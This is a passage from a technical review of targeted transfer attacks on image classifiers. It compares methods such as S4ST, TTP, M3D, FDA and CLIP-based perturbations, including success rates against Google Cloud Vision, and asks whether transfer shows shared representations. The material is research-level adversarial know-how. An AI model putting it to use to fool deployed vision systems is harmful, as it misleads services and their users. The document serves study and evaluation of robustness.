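Iterative attacks vary widely in how well they transfer. In the same paper, Liu and colleagues kept the loss, the surrogate and the 900 steps fixed and varied only how the attack alters the image before computing each gradient. Averaged over 14 victims, the targeted success rate was 0.8% with no alteration, 22.4% with the random resizing that the logit attack uses, and 83.0% with their own method, S4ST.

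S4ST mainly rescales the image by a random factor between about 0.6 and 1.7. It shrinks and pads the image when the factor is below 1, and crops and enlarges part of it when the factor is above 1. It does this separately in six blocks and also flips the whole image or changes its colours. The proposed reason for its success is that nearly all image classifiers train on randomly cropped and resized photographs, so they learn to tolerate changes of scale in similar ways.

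Attacks also differ in how their settings were chosen, which rarely gets attention. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers often choose settings by looking at the attack's success on the victims, which a real attacker could not do. They picked S4ST's settings using only the surrogate, by checking how well the attack still worked on it after a set of simple transformations of the images.

A further test compared S4ST with three generators on ten target classes, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 15 victim networks, five of which had some form of robust training. The last column of the table gives the published perturbation sizes converted to root-mean-square change per pixel value, assuming the images measured 224 by 224 pixels.

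| Attack | Images used for training | Average success | ViT | Typical change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | 1.2 million | 30.9% | 22.6% | 10.1 |
| TTP | 50,000 | 39.1% | 30.0% | 13.1 |
| M3D | 50,000 | 63.8% | 60.8% | 12.6 |
| Clean Feature Mixup | none | 71.5% | 56.3% | 15.5 |
| S4ST | none | 77.7% | 69.1% | 15.5 |

Both iterative attacks beat every generator on average, without any training data. M3D beat Clean Feature Mixup on one victim of the 15, ViT.

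The result is less one-sided than it looks. All five attacks had a budget of 16, but the last column shows that the iterative ones used nearly all of it and M3D used about four fifths. The effect of this difference can be roughly estimated from the logit attack, which lost 31 points on DenseNet-121 when its budget fell from 16 to 8, or about four points per unit. At that rate, an iterative attack with three units less would lose something like 12 points, close to S4ST's lead of 14 over M3D, so a test with equal typical changes might end nearly level. However, the generators were free to use the rest of their budget, and it is fair to count any failure to do so against them when asking which attack does most harm within a given limit.

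*Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same team, also compared the two methods on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of labels for each image. The team submitted 100 perturbed images for each of five target classes. The target was on the list for 35% of M3D's images and 57% of those made with an early version of S4ST. The scoring was equally lenient for both methods, since "dog" counted as a hit for "bulldog".

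### What a thousand generators would cost

The direct comparisons use ten target classes because TTP and M3D need a separate generator for each class. Using random targets in *Everywhere Attack* would have required 4,000 generators for its four surrogates.

Liu and colleagues put the training time of one M3D generator at about ten hours. At that rate, training one for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on one surrogate would take 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months, on a single graphics processor, and four surrogates would take more than four and a half years. C-GSP and other multi-target generators need far less training time, but their attacks succeed less often.

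An iterative attack instead has to optimize each image separately. S4ST's 900 steps took 1.45 seconds per image on the graphics processor that Liu and colleagues used, and 0.41 seconds in the earlier paper by Peng and colleagues, on the same model of processor. Dividing a generator's ten hours of training by these times gives a break-even point of between 25,000 and 88,000 images for one target class. The iterative attack saves time for an attacker who wants fewer images than that, or many different targets. For a million images of "parachute", training a generator is faster.

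M3D also depends on having enough training data. Its success was close to zero when Peng and colleagues retrained it with too few images. The images must also resemble the victim's training data, and an attacker on a commercial system may not have such images.

### The 2026 benchmark, victim by victim

Wang and colleagues ran more than 100 transfer attacks under the same settings to avoid such mismatches. For targeted attacks they used the 1,000 images of the 2017 competition, a perturbation budget of 16, ResNet-50 as the usual surrogate and 300 steps for iterative attacks. The 13 test models are four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences.

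The table shows selected results. L2T, which performed best overall, learns which alterations to apply to the image as the attack proceeds. The last column gives results recalculated without ResNet-50, because that network is the surrogate and success on it is not transfer.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | Average of 13 | Without ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
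| Logit | 57.2% | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 0.1% | 14.8% | 11.2% |
| TTP | 71.1% | 71.8% | 32.8% | 8.0% | 30.5% | 0.2% | 29.9% | 26.5% |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 99.1% | 54.2% | 46.9% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 37.7% | 32.4% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 64.2% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 54.7% | 0.2% | 41.3% | 36.4% |
| M3D | 88.5% | 89.2% | 59.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 46.8% | 43.3% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 0.2% | 56.6% | 53.0% |

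Leaving out ResNet-50 lowers every average by three to five points but doesn't change their order. All six attacks transfer worse to transformers, though some drop much more than others. TTP falls from 71.8% on VGG-16 to 8.0% on ViT, while L2T falls from 80.5% to 41.5%. Every attack in the table fools Swin more often than ViT.

No attack in the table did much better against the adversarially trained network than the 0.1% success rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Three other defences, which smooth or clean the image before classifying it, kept the success rates of all six attacks below 4%. The fifth defence, a denoiser called HGD, hardly helped. M3D still succeeded on 80.2% of images and L2T on 86.8%.

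One row of the full results contradicts this. The input transformation OPS scores 45.2% on the adversarially trained network, where every other attack scores near zero. The OPS figures for the defences are probably error rates that ended up in a table of targeted success rates. Untargeted attacks in the same benchmark score about 40% to 50% on that network, mostly because it misclassifies many images even without an attack, and the paper's only formula for success counts any wrong answer, not only the target class.

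The ResNet-50 column has problems too. An iterative attack with 300 steps should almost always succeed on its own surrogate, and most of those in the benchmark did. The logit attack reached only 57.2%, and a similar attack that rescales the logits reached 56.5%, so an error in a single row would not explain both results. TTP's 71.1% is also low compared with the 96% to 97% that Naseer and colleagues measured on the surrogate.

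The mismatch with earlier results is larger for iterative attacks than for TTP. These are the targeted success rates from ResNet-50 to VGG16 in the two papers:

| Attack | *Everywhere Attack* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SU | 63.9% | 6.2% |
| Logit | 61.9% | 22.8% |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 77.2% | 54.2% |
| TTP | 75.4% | 71.8% |

TTP lost less than four points, while SU lost nearly 58. The benchmark ran the iterative attacks for 300 steps, compared with 200 in the older paper, so too few steps cannot explain SU's loss.

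A difference in weights could explain part of this. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer ResNet-50 weights, which come from training with stronger data augmentation. If they used those weights themselves but took generators trained against the old ones, then TTP was attacking a network its generators had not been trained against, and its 71.1% is a transfer result. The iterative attacks would have had a different and perhaps poorer surrogate. Missing input diversity could also contribute. *Everywhere Attack* gave all its iterative attacks random resizing, whereas the benchmark starts by default from the plain momentum attack, and experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues show how much resizing matters. Neither explanation accounts for the logit attack's failure on its own surrogate, since Clean Feature Mixup also maximises a logit and reached 99.1% there.

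Wang and colleagues also do not state how many TTP and M3D generators they trained or for which target classes. The images' assigned targets come from across ImageNet, and covering them would require hundreds of generators. If Wang and colleagues used the ten usual classes, the generators had somewhat easier targets than the iterative attacks. The benchmark's ranking of M3D above Clean Feature Mixup is therefore no more secure than the opposite ranking in the S4ST paper.

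Without the ResNet-50 column, the logit attack averages 11.2%, compared with 6.3% for feature-space fine-tuning and 4.3% for the Poincaré and triplet loss. This also weakens the conclusion of Wang and colleagues that attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on the logits. They count the Poincaré and triplet loss as a feature method, although it measures distances between logits and the target label.

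They warn that comparing attacks across categories may mislead, because an attacker can combine methods from several, and they recommend comparing methods within a category. By that standard, L2T's lead of ten points over M3D does not show that iterative attacks beat generators. L2T alters the input and would work with another loss or several surrogates, while M3D is a complete attack with its own training. Comparing the strongest combination of each kind, using equal compute, would be more informative. The S4ST paper comes closest to such a test, although its generators had used less of their budget and its iterative attacks needed no training.

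## Transfer between networks with different data, labels or training

Nearly all the tests described so far used two networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs with the same 1,000 labels. A perturbation that works on both may add patterns that any network would classify as the target class, such as a parachute, or it may only exploit quirks of one collection of photographs. Experimenters can distinguish these possibilities by changing the photographs, labels, training method or network design one at a time. CD-MTA's tests on birds, aircraft and cars changed the photographs and labels together, and about one attack in ten succeeded.

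### The same classes in different photographs

Inkawhich and colleagues built two small datasets from ImageNet to test the multi-layer version of FDA, which uses auxiliary classifiers to push middle-layer features towards the target class. Each set has 15 broad classes, each combining three to five ImageNet classes. Ten of these, such as "bird", "fish" and "boat", occur in both sets but combine different ImageNet classes. The birds in set A are bramblings, juncos, bulbuls, jays and magpies, while those in set B are house finches, indigo buntings, robins, chickadees and water ouzels. The two sets have no photographs in common.

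They trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 on each set, then used the ResNets to make adversarial images and tested them on the DenseNets. The attacks started from images of the ten shared classes that both networks classified correctly, and targeted each of the other nine classes in turn. The table gives targeted success with a perturbation budget of 16.

| Attack | Surrogate A, victim B | Surrogate B, victim B | Surrogate B, victim A | Surrogate A, victim A |
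|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack | 11.7% | 21.4% | 11.4% | 19.2% |
| FDA, one layer | 45.8% | 60.8% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| FDA, five layers and output term | 63.1% | 78.5% | 56.2% | 77.8% |

When the two networks were trained on different photographs, the success rate of the strongest version of FDA fell by 15 percentage points on one victim and 22 on the other, so it kept 80% and 72% of its success. The momentum attack kept only 55% and 59%. Most of FDA's success therefore does not depend on the two networks being trained on the same images.

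Part of the loss comes from the victim's lower accuracy on A's kinds of fish and birds. The victim, a DenseNet-121 trained on set B, recognised 95.5% of B's test photographs from the shared classes but only 87.9% of A's, so even a perfect imitation of A's fish would sometimes fail. Scaling the 78.5% down in proportion gives about 72%, so this lower accuracy explains perhaps six of the 15 lost points.

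The test is still mild because both sets are parts of ImageNet. Their photographs probably have more similar framing, lighting and backgrounds than they would if the victim network had been trained on an unrelated collection.

Inkawhich and colleagues also had to search again for the best layers. In the 15-class ResNet-50, the search picked the 14th of the 16 blocks first, then the 13th and the 15th, whereas it had picked the 12th first in the 1,000-class ResNet-50. The best depth for an attack therefore depends on what the network has learned as well as on its design.

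### Broad labels against narrow ones

In another test, the surrogate was a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the victim was a DenseNet-121 trained only on the 15 classes in B. To target "bird", the attack picked one of the five kinds of bird in B at random, such as "robin". FDA on five layers, without the output term, reached 45.5%, compared with 75.4% when the surrogate was also trained on set B. The momentum attack reached 3.3%.

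The output term, which adds the surrogate's own cross-entropy loss to the attack, lowered FDA's success here from 45.5% to 36.3%, although it had raised success by 19 points between two 1,000-class networks. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the two networks' decision boundaries differ too much for the surrogate's to help.

For example, suppose the attack has changed a dog photograph so that the surrogate gives "robin" and "chickadee" a probability of 0.5 each. For a victim with a single class "bird", the attack may already be finished. But the cross-entropy loss for "robin" is still 0.69, and its gradient pushes the image away from "chickadee", across a boundary that the victim does not have. Every such step uses up some of the perturbation budget. The attacker could instead minimise the loss for the sum of the five bird probabilities, and that loss would already be zero in this example.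 If this change to the output term helped, it would support the explanation.

The error rates fit this account. The output term lowered the victim's error rate from 59.2% to 48.8%, about as much as it lowered targeted success, and about three quarters of the errors still hit the target. So the term left more images in their original class rather than sending more of them to other wrong classes, as one would expect if the attack had wasted steps. But Inkawhich and colleagues reused the layers and the weight of the output term from their 1,000-class tests, so poor tuning may explain some of the drop.

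The opposite arrangement is much harder for the attacker. From a 15-class ResNet-50 to the 1,000-class DenseNet-121, FDA with five layers and the output term reached 12.6% from set A and 12.2% from set B, while the momentum attack reached about 1%. The same version of FDA reached 57.9% between two 1,000-class networks.

The scoring exaggerates this drop. When the target was "dog", an attack succeeded only if the victim classified the image as one of the five breeds in the surrogate's "dog" class. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds, and the surrogate was not trained to tell those five from similar ones. A surrogate trained on a third set, with 20 broad classes made from 100 ImageNet classes, reached 23.9%. The first two sets contain 73 ImageNet classes each, so the doubling seems too large to come from the extra photographs alone. The choice of classes may also matter.

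### A surrogate trained without labels

MoCo is a method for training a network on unlabelled photographs. It makes two randomly altered versions of each photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to give the two versions similar features. It also trains the network to give different photographs different features, even if both show parachutes.

Naseer and colleagues trained their perturbation generator, TTP, with a frozen MoCo network as the surrogate. MoCo learns without labels, and TTP can use it because its matching loss needs no class probabilities. With this surrogate, TTP still beat the two older generators, whose surrogates were trained on labels.

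The comparison does not show how much labels matter, because TTP's smoothing and augmentation may explain its lead over the older generators. A more direct test would compare TTP using MoCo as the surrogate with TTP using a surrogate of the same design trained on labels.

*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) describes a generator trained on features of transformers that were themselves trained without labels. Generators and iterative attacks that used a supervised ViT as the surrogate matched it in only two cases. Generators with convolutional surrogates did slightly better when the victim was from the same family as the surrogate. The paper counts any wrong answer as a success, so its results are only indirect evidence about targeted attacks.

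*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* reports successful attacks on encoders trained with ten self-supervised methods. But the attacker has the victim's own encoder, so the test does not measure transfer between encoders.

### The same design, trained differently

Naseer and colleagues also attacked several versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in their training, using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. One was trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each photograph. The others were trained on stylised photographs, with or without ordinary ones, or on adversarial images with their correct labels.

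| Victim's training | Accuracy on clean photographs | TTP, budget 16 | TTP, budget 16, four ResNet surrogates | TTP, budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.5% | 73.1% | 88.8% | 78.7% |
| Stylised and ordinary photographs | 74.6% | 87.4% | 93.0% | 91.3% |
| Stylised photographs only | 60.2% | 30.2% | 57.8% | 41.5% |
| Adversarial, length up to 0.1 | 74.8% | 45.4% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Adversarial, length up to 0.5 | 73.2% | 2.0% | 7.6% | 30.9% |
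| Adversarial, up to 0.5 per value | 73.7% | 4.6% | 14.2% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial, up to 1 per value | 72.1% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 16.4% |

The perturbations in adversarial training were tiny. Two of the networks trained against changes of at most half a level or one level per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. The other two trained against changes of limited Euclidean length, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On this scale, an attack that changes every pixel value by the full 16 levels allowed has a length of about 24, which is about fifty times a limit of 0.5.

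Even so, training against changes of half a level reduced TTP's success far more than a change of architecture did. TTP succeeded on 97.0% of images on the ordinary ResNet-50, 81.6% on DenseNet-121 and only 4.6% on this adversarially trained ResNet-50, which classifies clean photographs almost as well as the ordinary one.

Doubling the perturbation budget raised success on that network tenfold, to 46.8%. So the network does respond to the target patterns the generator learned from an ordinary network, but only when they are stronger. On the network trained only on stylised photographs, the larger budget added just 11 points, possibly because this network ignores some of the patterns at any strength, though it also recognises fewer real photographs of any class.

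FDA is more fragile than TTP. In Naseer and colleagues' smaller test, the success rate of FDA on several layers was 48.3% on DenseNet-121, but only 20.3% on a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, 5.0% on one trained on stylised photographs and 0.6% on one with adversarial training at half a level.

### Network families and the weakness of VGG

The next table gives TTP's targeted success within and between three families of convolutional networks, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

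| Surrogate | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 98.5% | 45.8% | 45.9% | 27.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 58.9% | 97.6% | 68.7% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.2% | 81.6% | 97.0% | 80.6% |

Targeted attacks made on ResNet-50 transfer to VGG19 much better than attacks made on VGG19 transfer to ResNet-50. Similarity cannot explain this gap, because it is the same in both directions. Naseer and colleagues point out that ResNets and DenseNets share shortcut connections, which VGG lacks, but that doesn't depend on direction either. Some networks must therefore be better surrogates than others, or easier to fool.

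Attacks do not consistently transfer better between networks of the same family. From ResNet-50, TTP did as well on DenseNet-121 as on ResNet-152. FDA with five layers and the output term did much better within the DenseNet family, reaching 77.1% from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 and 50.1% to ResNet-50. From ResNet-50, however, it reached only 51.6% on ResNet-152 and 57.9% on DenseNet-121, although Inkawhich and colleagues had tuned the ResNet-50 layers on DenseNet-121.

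The asymmetry also depends on the attack. In Chen and colleagues' tests, TTP reached 16.4% from Inception-v3 to ResNet-152 and 62.0% in the other direction. Dual-Flow, their generator built from a diffusion model, reached 77.1% and 69.6% respectively, so Inception-v3 was a poor surrogate for TTP but a good one for Dual-Flow. VGG19's quality as a surrogate also seems to depend on the attack, since M3D, which uses a pair of disagreeing surrogates, raised success from VGG19 to ResNet-50 to 81.9%. A poor surrogate probably has usable features of the target class, but also many quirks of its own that a simple attack exploits first.

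Naseer and colleagues found that perturbations from ResNets and DenseNets transferred better to VGG networks with batch normalisation than to those without it.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

Targeted attacks succeed much less often when the victim is a transformer. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, TTP's success rate was 71.8% on VGG-16 but 8.0% on ViT. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop at a budget of 32, twice the usual one. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, feature-space fine-tuning reached 94.5% on DenseNets, 33.9% on Swin transformers and 26.5% on ViTs.

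Transfer between networks can also be stronger in one direction than the other, at least for untargeted attacks. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that attacks made using ViT caused four convolutional networks to misclassify 67% to 86% of images, while attacks made using Inception-v3 were much less effective on ViT.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, improved transfer to transformers by adversarially training the surrogate instead of the victim. They ran the logit attack for 300 steps from several versions of ResNet-50 and gave each of 1,000 images a different target class. The victims included CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet labels and classifies an image by finding the class name whose text embedding is closest to the image's embedding.

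| Surrogate ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG16 | ViT | CLIP | Average of ten victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.9% | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 35.0% |
| Adversarial, length up to 0.1 | 84.0% | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% | 62.5% |
| Adversarial, length up to 1 | 67.0% | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |

A slightly robust surrogate raises the success rate by six points on DenseNet-121, which the ordinary surrogate already attacked well, and by far more on the victims that differ most from the surrogate. Springer and colleagues think that slightly robust networks rely on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network, whereas a very robust network ignores many fragile features that its victims use. The 36.0% success rate on ViT in 2021 is also a reason to doubt that *AIM*'s 2025 attack was the first to succeed on transformers.

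*The Scissors Effect* (2026) also finds that adversarially trained surrogates do better with the plain momentum attack, though success rates were very low. Targeted attacks on Swin succeeded 0.2% of the time when made on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 2.7% when made on an adversarially trained one. Randomly resizing the image, which helps most attacks, raised the first rate to 0.7% but lowered the second to 1.8%. Springer and colleagues used random resizing throughout, so their figures for robust surrogates may be too low.

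### CLIP as the surrogate

Xu and colleagues reversed the roles and attacked ImageNet classifiers from CLIP. Their method optimises one fixed perturbation $T$ that the attacker adds to every image. It starts from the change that the perturbation causes in CLIP's image embedding, $D_x = E_I(x+T) - E_I(x)$, and from the difference between the text embeddings of each class name $k$ and the name of the image's true class, $D_k = E_T(k) - E_T(y)$. The loss is a cross-entropy over the cosine similarities between the two:

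$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(D_x,\, D_{y^*})}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(D_x,\, D_k)}}$$

Taking the difference between two image embeddings removes biases that the attacker's images share. If all the images have a slight blue tint, the tint shifts both embeddings by about the same amount and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

This form of the loss also avoids a problem with ordinary cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the target's probability with 1,000 classes can never exceed $e/(e + 999\,e^{-1})$, or about 0.7%, so the gradient with respect to the target's similarity stays near its maximum.

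The attacker optimised $T$ on images from a larger version of ImageNet, after removing the classes the victims had learned. The table gives targeted success at a budget of 32 for the class "hen", averaged within each family of victims. CGNC is the generator that receives the target class as a text embedding.

| Victims | Fine-tuning, from ResNet-50 | Fine-tuning, from CLIP | CGNC, from ResNet-50 | CGNC, from CLIP | Xu and colleagues, from CLIP |
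|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 78.6% | 1.6% | 80.8% | 33.9% | 65.8% |
| DenseNet | 94.5% | 11.0% | 88.4% | 45.3% | 80.1% |
| ViT | 26.5% | 23.6% | 27.5% | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| Swin | 33.9% | 11.7% | 49.1% | 10.7% | 40.8% |
| Average of seven families | 65.3% | 11.2% | 66.9% | 28.2% | 69.7% |

The older attacks mostly became much less successful when CLIP replaced ResNet-50 as the source network, except against ViT victims, where fine-tuning lost little of its success and CGNC's success rate more than doubled. The CLIP network in this test is also a ViT, so for these victims a similar design made up for the different data, labels and training.

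The attack by Xu and colleagues transferred about as well from CLIP as the best older attacks did from ResNet-50. This is the strongest evidence that targeted transfer does not need shared labels or a shared training set. However, the ImageNet result covers only one target class, hen, and uses a budget of 32, twice the usual 16. On CIFAR-10, halving the budget from 32 to 16 cut the attack's success rate from 96.3% to 71.1%. CLIP was also trained on about two billion captioned web images, which surely included many hens and may have included some ImageNet photographs.

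ImageNet classifiers can also help guide an attack that queries CLIP with trial images. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) reports that such an attack improved markedly as the attacker used more ImageNet classifiers as surrogates.

### What remained of the success rate

The table compares the main results, but their references are not equally good. For stylised training, the reference victim was trained on ordinary photographs as well as stylised images. For adversarial training and for VGG19, the reference is the success rate on the surrogate itself. The 57.9% comes from a test with single ImageNet classes as targets.

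| Factor no longer shared | Attack | Success with the factor shared | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Momentum attack | 21.4% | 11.7% |
| Photographs | FDA, five layers and output term | 78.5% | 63.1% |
| Label detail: surrogate 1,000 classes, victim 15 | FDA, five layers | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Label detail and most photographs: surrogate 15 classes, victim 1,000 | FDA, five layers and output term | 57.9% | 12.6% |
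| Labels in the surrogate's training | TTP from MoCo | no direct comparison | above both older generators with labelled surrogates |
| Ordinary photographs in the victim's training | TTP | 87.4% | 30.2% |
| Ordinary training, against adversarial training at half a level | TTP | 97.0% | 4.6% |
| Design: ResNet-50 to VGG19 | TTP | 97.0% | 78.2% |
| Design: ResNet-50 to ViT instead of DenseNet | Fine-tuning, budget 32 | 94.5% | 26.5% |
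| Data, labels and training method: CLIP as surrogate | Fine-tuning, budget 32 | 65.3% | 11.2% |
| Data, labels and training method: CLIP as surrogate | Xu and colleagues, budget 32 | no direct comparison | 69.7% |

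## Do successful transfers show that networks represent classes alike?

Targeted transfer gets weaker when the victim network was trained on different photographs, with different labels or by a different method, but some of it usually survives. This may suggest that different networks represent a class such as parachutes in the same way, though that could mean either of two things.

The weak claim is that the same image patterns count as evidence for a class in different networks, so that a faint canopy texture raises the score for "parachute" in both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The strong claim is that the networks' internal representations of the class are alike, so that parachute photographs produce similar feature maps in both networks, or at least feature maps that a simple transformation turns into one another.

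### Same answers, different features

The weak claim can hold perfectly while the features differ, as Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Suppose a network computes a score $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of features and $w$ holds the weights of the last layer. A second network multiplies the features by an invertible matrix $Q^{-1}$, and its last layer undoes the change:

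$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w, \qquad \tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w^\top Q\, Q^{-1} \phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The two networks give the same score to every possible image, so every pixel perturbation transfers perfectly, but a change made directly to the features does not. Adding $\delta$ to the features changes the first network's score by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. When $Q$ is a random rotation of 512 features and $\delta$ is the most damaging change for the first network, the effect on the second is on average about 3.5% as large and equally likely to be in either direction.

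Gupta and colleagues found the same difference in trained networks. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed, and optimised a single perturbation to make 20 images of one class be classified as another chosen class. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly worse. Perturbations added to the features of one layer worked on the attacked networks but mostly failed on the others, though those at the earliest layer tested sometimes transferred a little.

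This is not evidence against FDA, the attack that models the target class with auxiliary classifiers, because FDA changes pixels and uses the features only to choose those changes. The feature test is also very strict. It adds the same numbers to the same units, which assumes that each unit has the same function in both networks, so it would fail if the units were merely in a different order.

Whether two representations are alike therefore depends on which differences one ignores. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) uses three standards. The strictest allows only a reordering of the units, a looser one allows a rotation, and the loosest allows any linear map. The two networks in the proof are identical by the loosest standard. But the trick in the proof also works with a nonlinear change of the features, provided the later layers can undo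 it, so identical outputs don't guarantee that two networks are alike by any of the three standards.

### The argument from transfer

The reasoning that leads from transfer to the strong claim goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker builds the perturbation from the surrogate's features for the target class.
2. The perturbation moves the victim to the same class.
3. Perturbations built from the surrogate's output do so less often.
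4. So the surrogate and the victim share their features for that class.

Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that FDA's results extend the theory of convergent learning, which holds that separately trained networks learn the same features. The early evidence for that theory was mixed. *Convergent Learning* (2015) found that networks learned some features reliably and others only some of the time. It also found that groups of units spanned the same low-dimensional subspaces in different networks, but the individual units within them differed.

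The third premise, that feature attacks transfer better, was true of the ten-step attacks that FDA first competed with. It is doubtful now, because the logit attack, which uses only the surrogate's output, transfers well when run for hundreds of steps, and generators trained with rescaled cross-entropy did better than TTP. Feature attacks therefore no longer have a clear advantage for shared features to explain.

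The first premise is true of FDA, but what it describes may not be the cause of the transfer. A generator that must work on 50,000 photographs cannot rely on features peculiar to any one of them, whatever loss it trains with. Training on many images therefore acts as regularisation, making the generator more likely to produce patterns that other networks also respond to. Random resizing probably has a similar effect for a single image.

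The success rate also depends heavily on the attack. In the S4ST experiment, changing only how the attack altered the image raised the average rate from almost nothing to 83%, although the networks' representations of parachutes did not change. A low rate may therefore only mean that the attack's search was poor, while a high rate sets a lower limit on what the networks have in common at the level of inputs.

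Another difficulty with "features for the target class" is that an image can have those features without looking like the class. Sabour and colleagues' images copied another image's features without coming to look like it. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports the same for ordinary networks, but finds that in adversarially trained networks, images with matching features also look alike. An attack on an ordinary surrogate can therefore reproduce the features of a parachute without adding anything to the image that looks like one.

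An image that has a class's features in one network is often misclassified by others. A metamer of a photograph is a synthetic image that gives a network nearly the same features at some layer as the photograph does. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared metamers from an ordinary network with metamers from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Other networks classified the ResNet-50's metamers well at every depth, but their accuracy dropped sharply on metamers from a late layer of the ordinary network. If ordinary networks had similar late features for parachutes, an image with those features in one network should have them in the others. The drop is fairly direct evidence against the strong claim that ordinary networks represent classes alike in their late layers, though metamers are odd images and the networks may agree better on real ones.

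### Patterns that people recognise too

Zhao and colleagues explain targeted transfer in a way that needs only the weak claim. They think it relies on robust, semantic features, which people understand and many kinds of network can be expected to learn. They consider untargeted transfer fundamentally different because it can work through non-robust features. These are patterns that help predict the class in the training data, but people do not notice them and a tiny change can reverse them.

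Their main evidence is what the perturbations look like. When they ran the logit attack from noise and let it change the image without limit, the resulting images contained recognisable parts of the target class. They then made one perturbation for each of the 1,000 target classes by running the attack on a plain grey image with the usual limit of 16, and added each perturbation to 1,000 photographs. On average, VGG16 classified 65.9% of the altered photographs as the target class, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 about 22%, and Inception-v3 4.7%. The perturbations were made without any photographs, so they must have acted as evidence for the class on their own. However, each one seems to have been tested on the network it came from, so this is a result about single networks.

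A test on Google Cloud Vision fits the distinction between untargeted transfer, which removes the true label, and targeted transfer, which produces the target label. Zhao and colleagues optimised images against four networks together and submitted 100 images made with each loss. The logit loss and cross-entropy each removed the true label from the service's list for 51% of images, but the target appeared on the list for 18% of the images made with the logit loss and 7% of those made with cross-entropy.

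If the view is right, the second premise is little evidence of how the victim network works internally. A mercury thermometer and a digital one both respond to heat, but that doesn't show that they have similar parts. At a perturbation budget of 16, the target's pattern is faintly visible, and any competent classifier may respond to it.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, raise the related worry that, in untargeted tests, a change of 16 levels can damage an image enough to lower many networks' accuracy even if the networks have no weakness in common. The researchers recommend targeted tests as one safeguard, since general damage seldom produces one particular label. That safeguard does not help here, because a visible canopy pattern produces exactly the label "parachute". They also ran targeted attacks at a budget of 4 levels,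 most of which almost never succeeded. This would be expected if the attack has to draw something recognisable, but also if it pushes along a hidden direction that the networks share and the budget is too small to push far enough.

The view has less support for people than for classifiers. Zhao and colleagues judged the patterns by eye and did not ask anyone else to name the class, whereas DenseNet-121 recognised the target class in about half of M3D's perturbations when shown them without the photographs. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) cites earlier work in which other networks' success at recognising a network's metamers strongly predicted whether people could recognise them. It reports that late-layer metamers of single networks remain unrecognisable to people, but that optimising one image against several networks can make it recognisable.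 Attackers who use several surrogates probably benefit for the same reason.

### What the victim's middle layers show

A defender of the strong claim can also point to evidence beyond the victim's output. Using auxiliary classifiers, Inkawhich and colleagues found that the best FDA attacks raised the target's probability throughout the victim's layers, and that each surrogate's best layer stayed the same when the victim changed.

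The raised probabilities rule out the possibility that the victim's middle layers still represent a dog and only its last layers make the error. They do not show that the victim's parachute features resemble the surrogate's, because each auxiliary classifier was trained on the network it was attached to. If such classifiers were trained on the two networks in Gupta and colleagues' proof, the second network's classifier could absorb the matrix $Q$ into its first layer and return the same probabilities as the first's. Equal probabilities can therefore come from quite different features.

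The same surrogate layer works best for every victim, but this is even weaker evidence that networks represent classes alike, because a result that does not change with the victim is most naturally explained by the surrogate. That layer might be the depth where the surrogate's classes become separable enough to target.

Attacks also do not transfer best from the layers where networks are most alike. Kapoor and colleagues compared pairs of networks of the same design (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG16 and VGG19) trained from different random weights. By all three standards of similarity, the features agreed most in the earliest layers and less with depth. The same trend held between different designs. Yet FDA's attacks from early layers seldom reached the target class. Plausibly, an attack transfers best from the deepest layer whose features still resemble the victim's, since it needs features that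 both identify the target class and bear some resemblance to the victim's. This would be a graded version of the strong claim, and it is the best support the layer experiments can give that claim.

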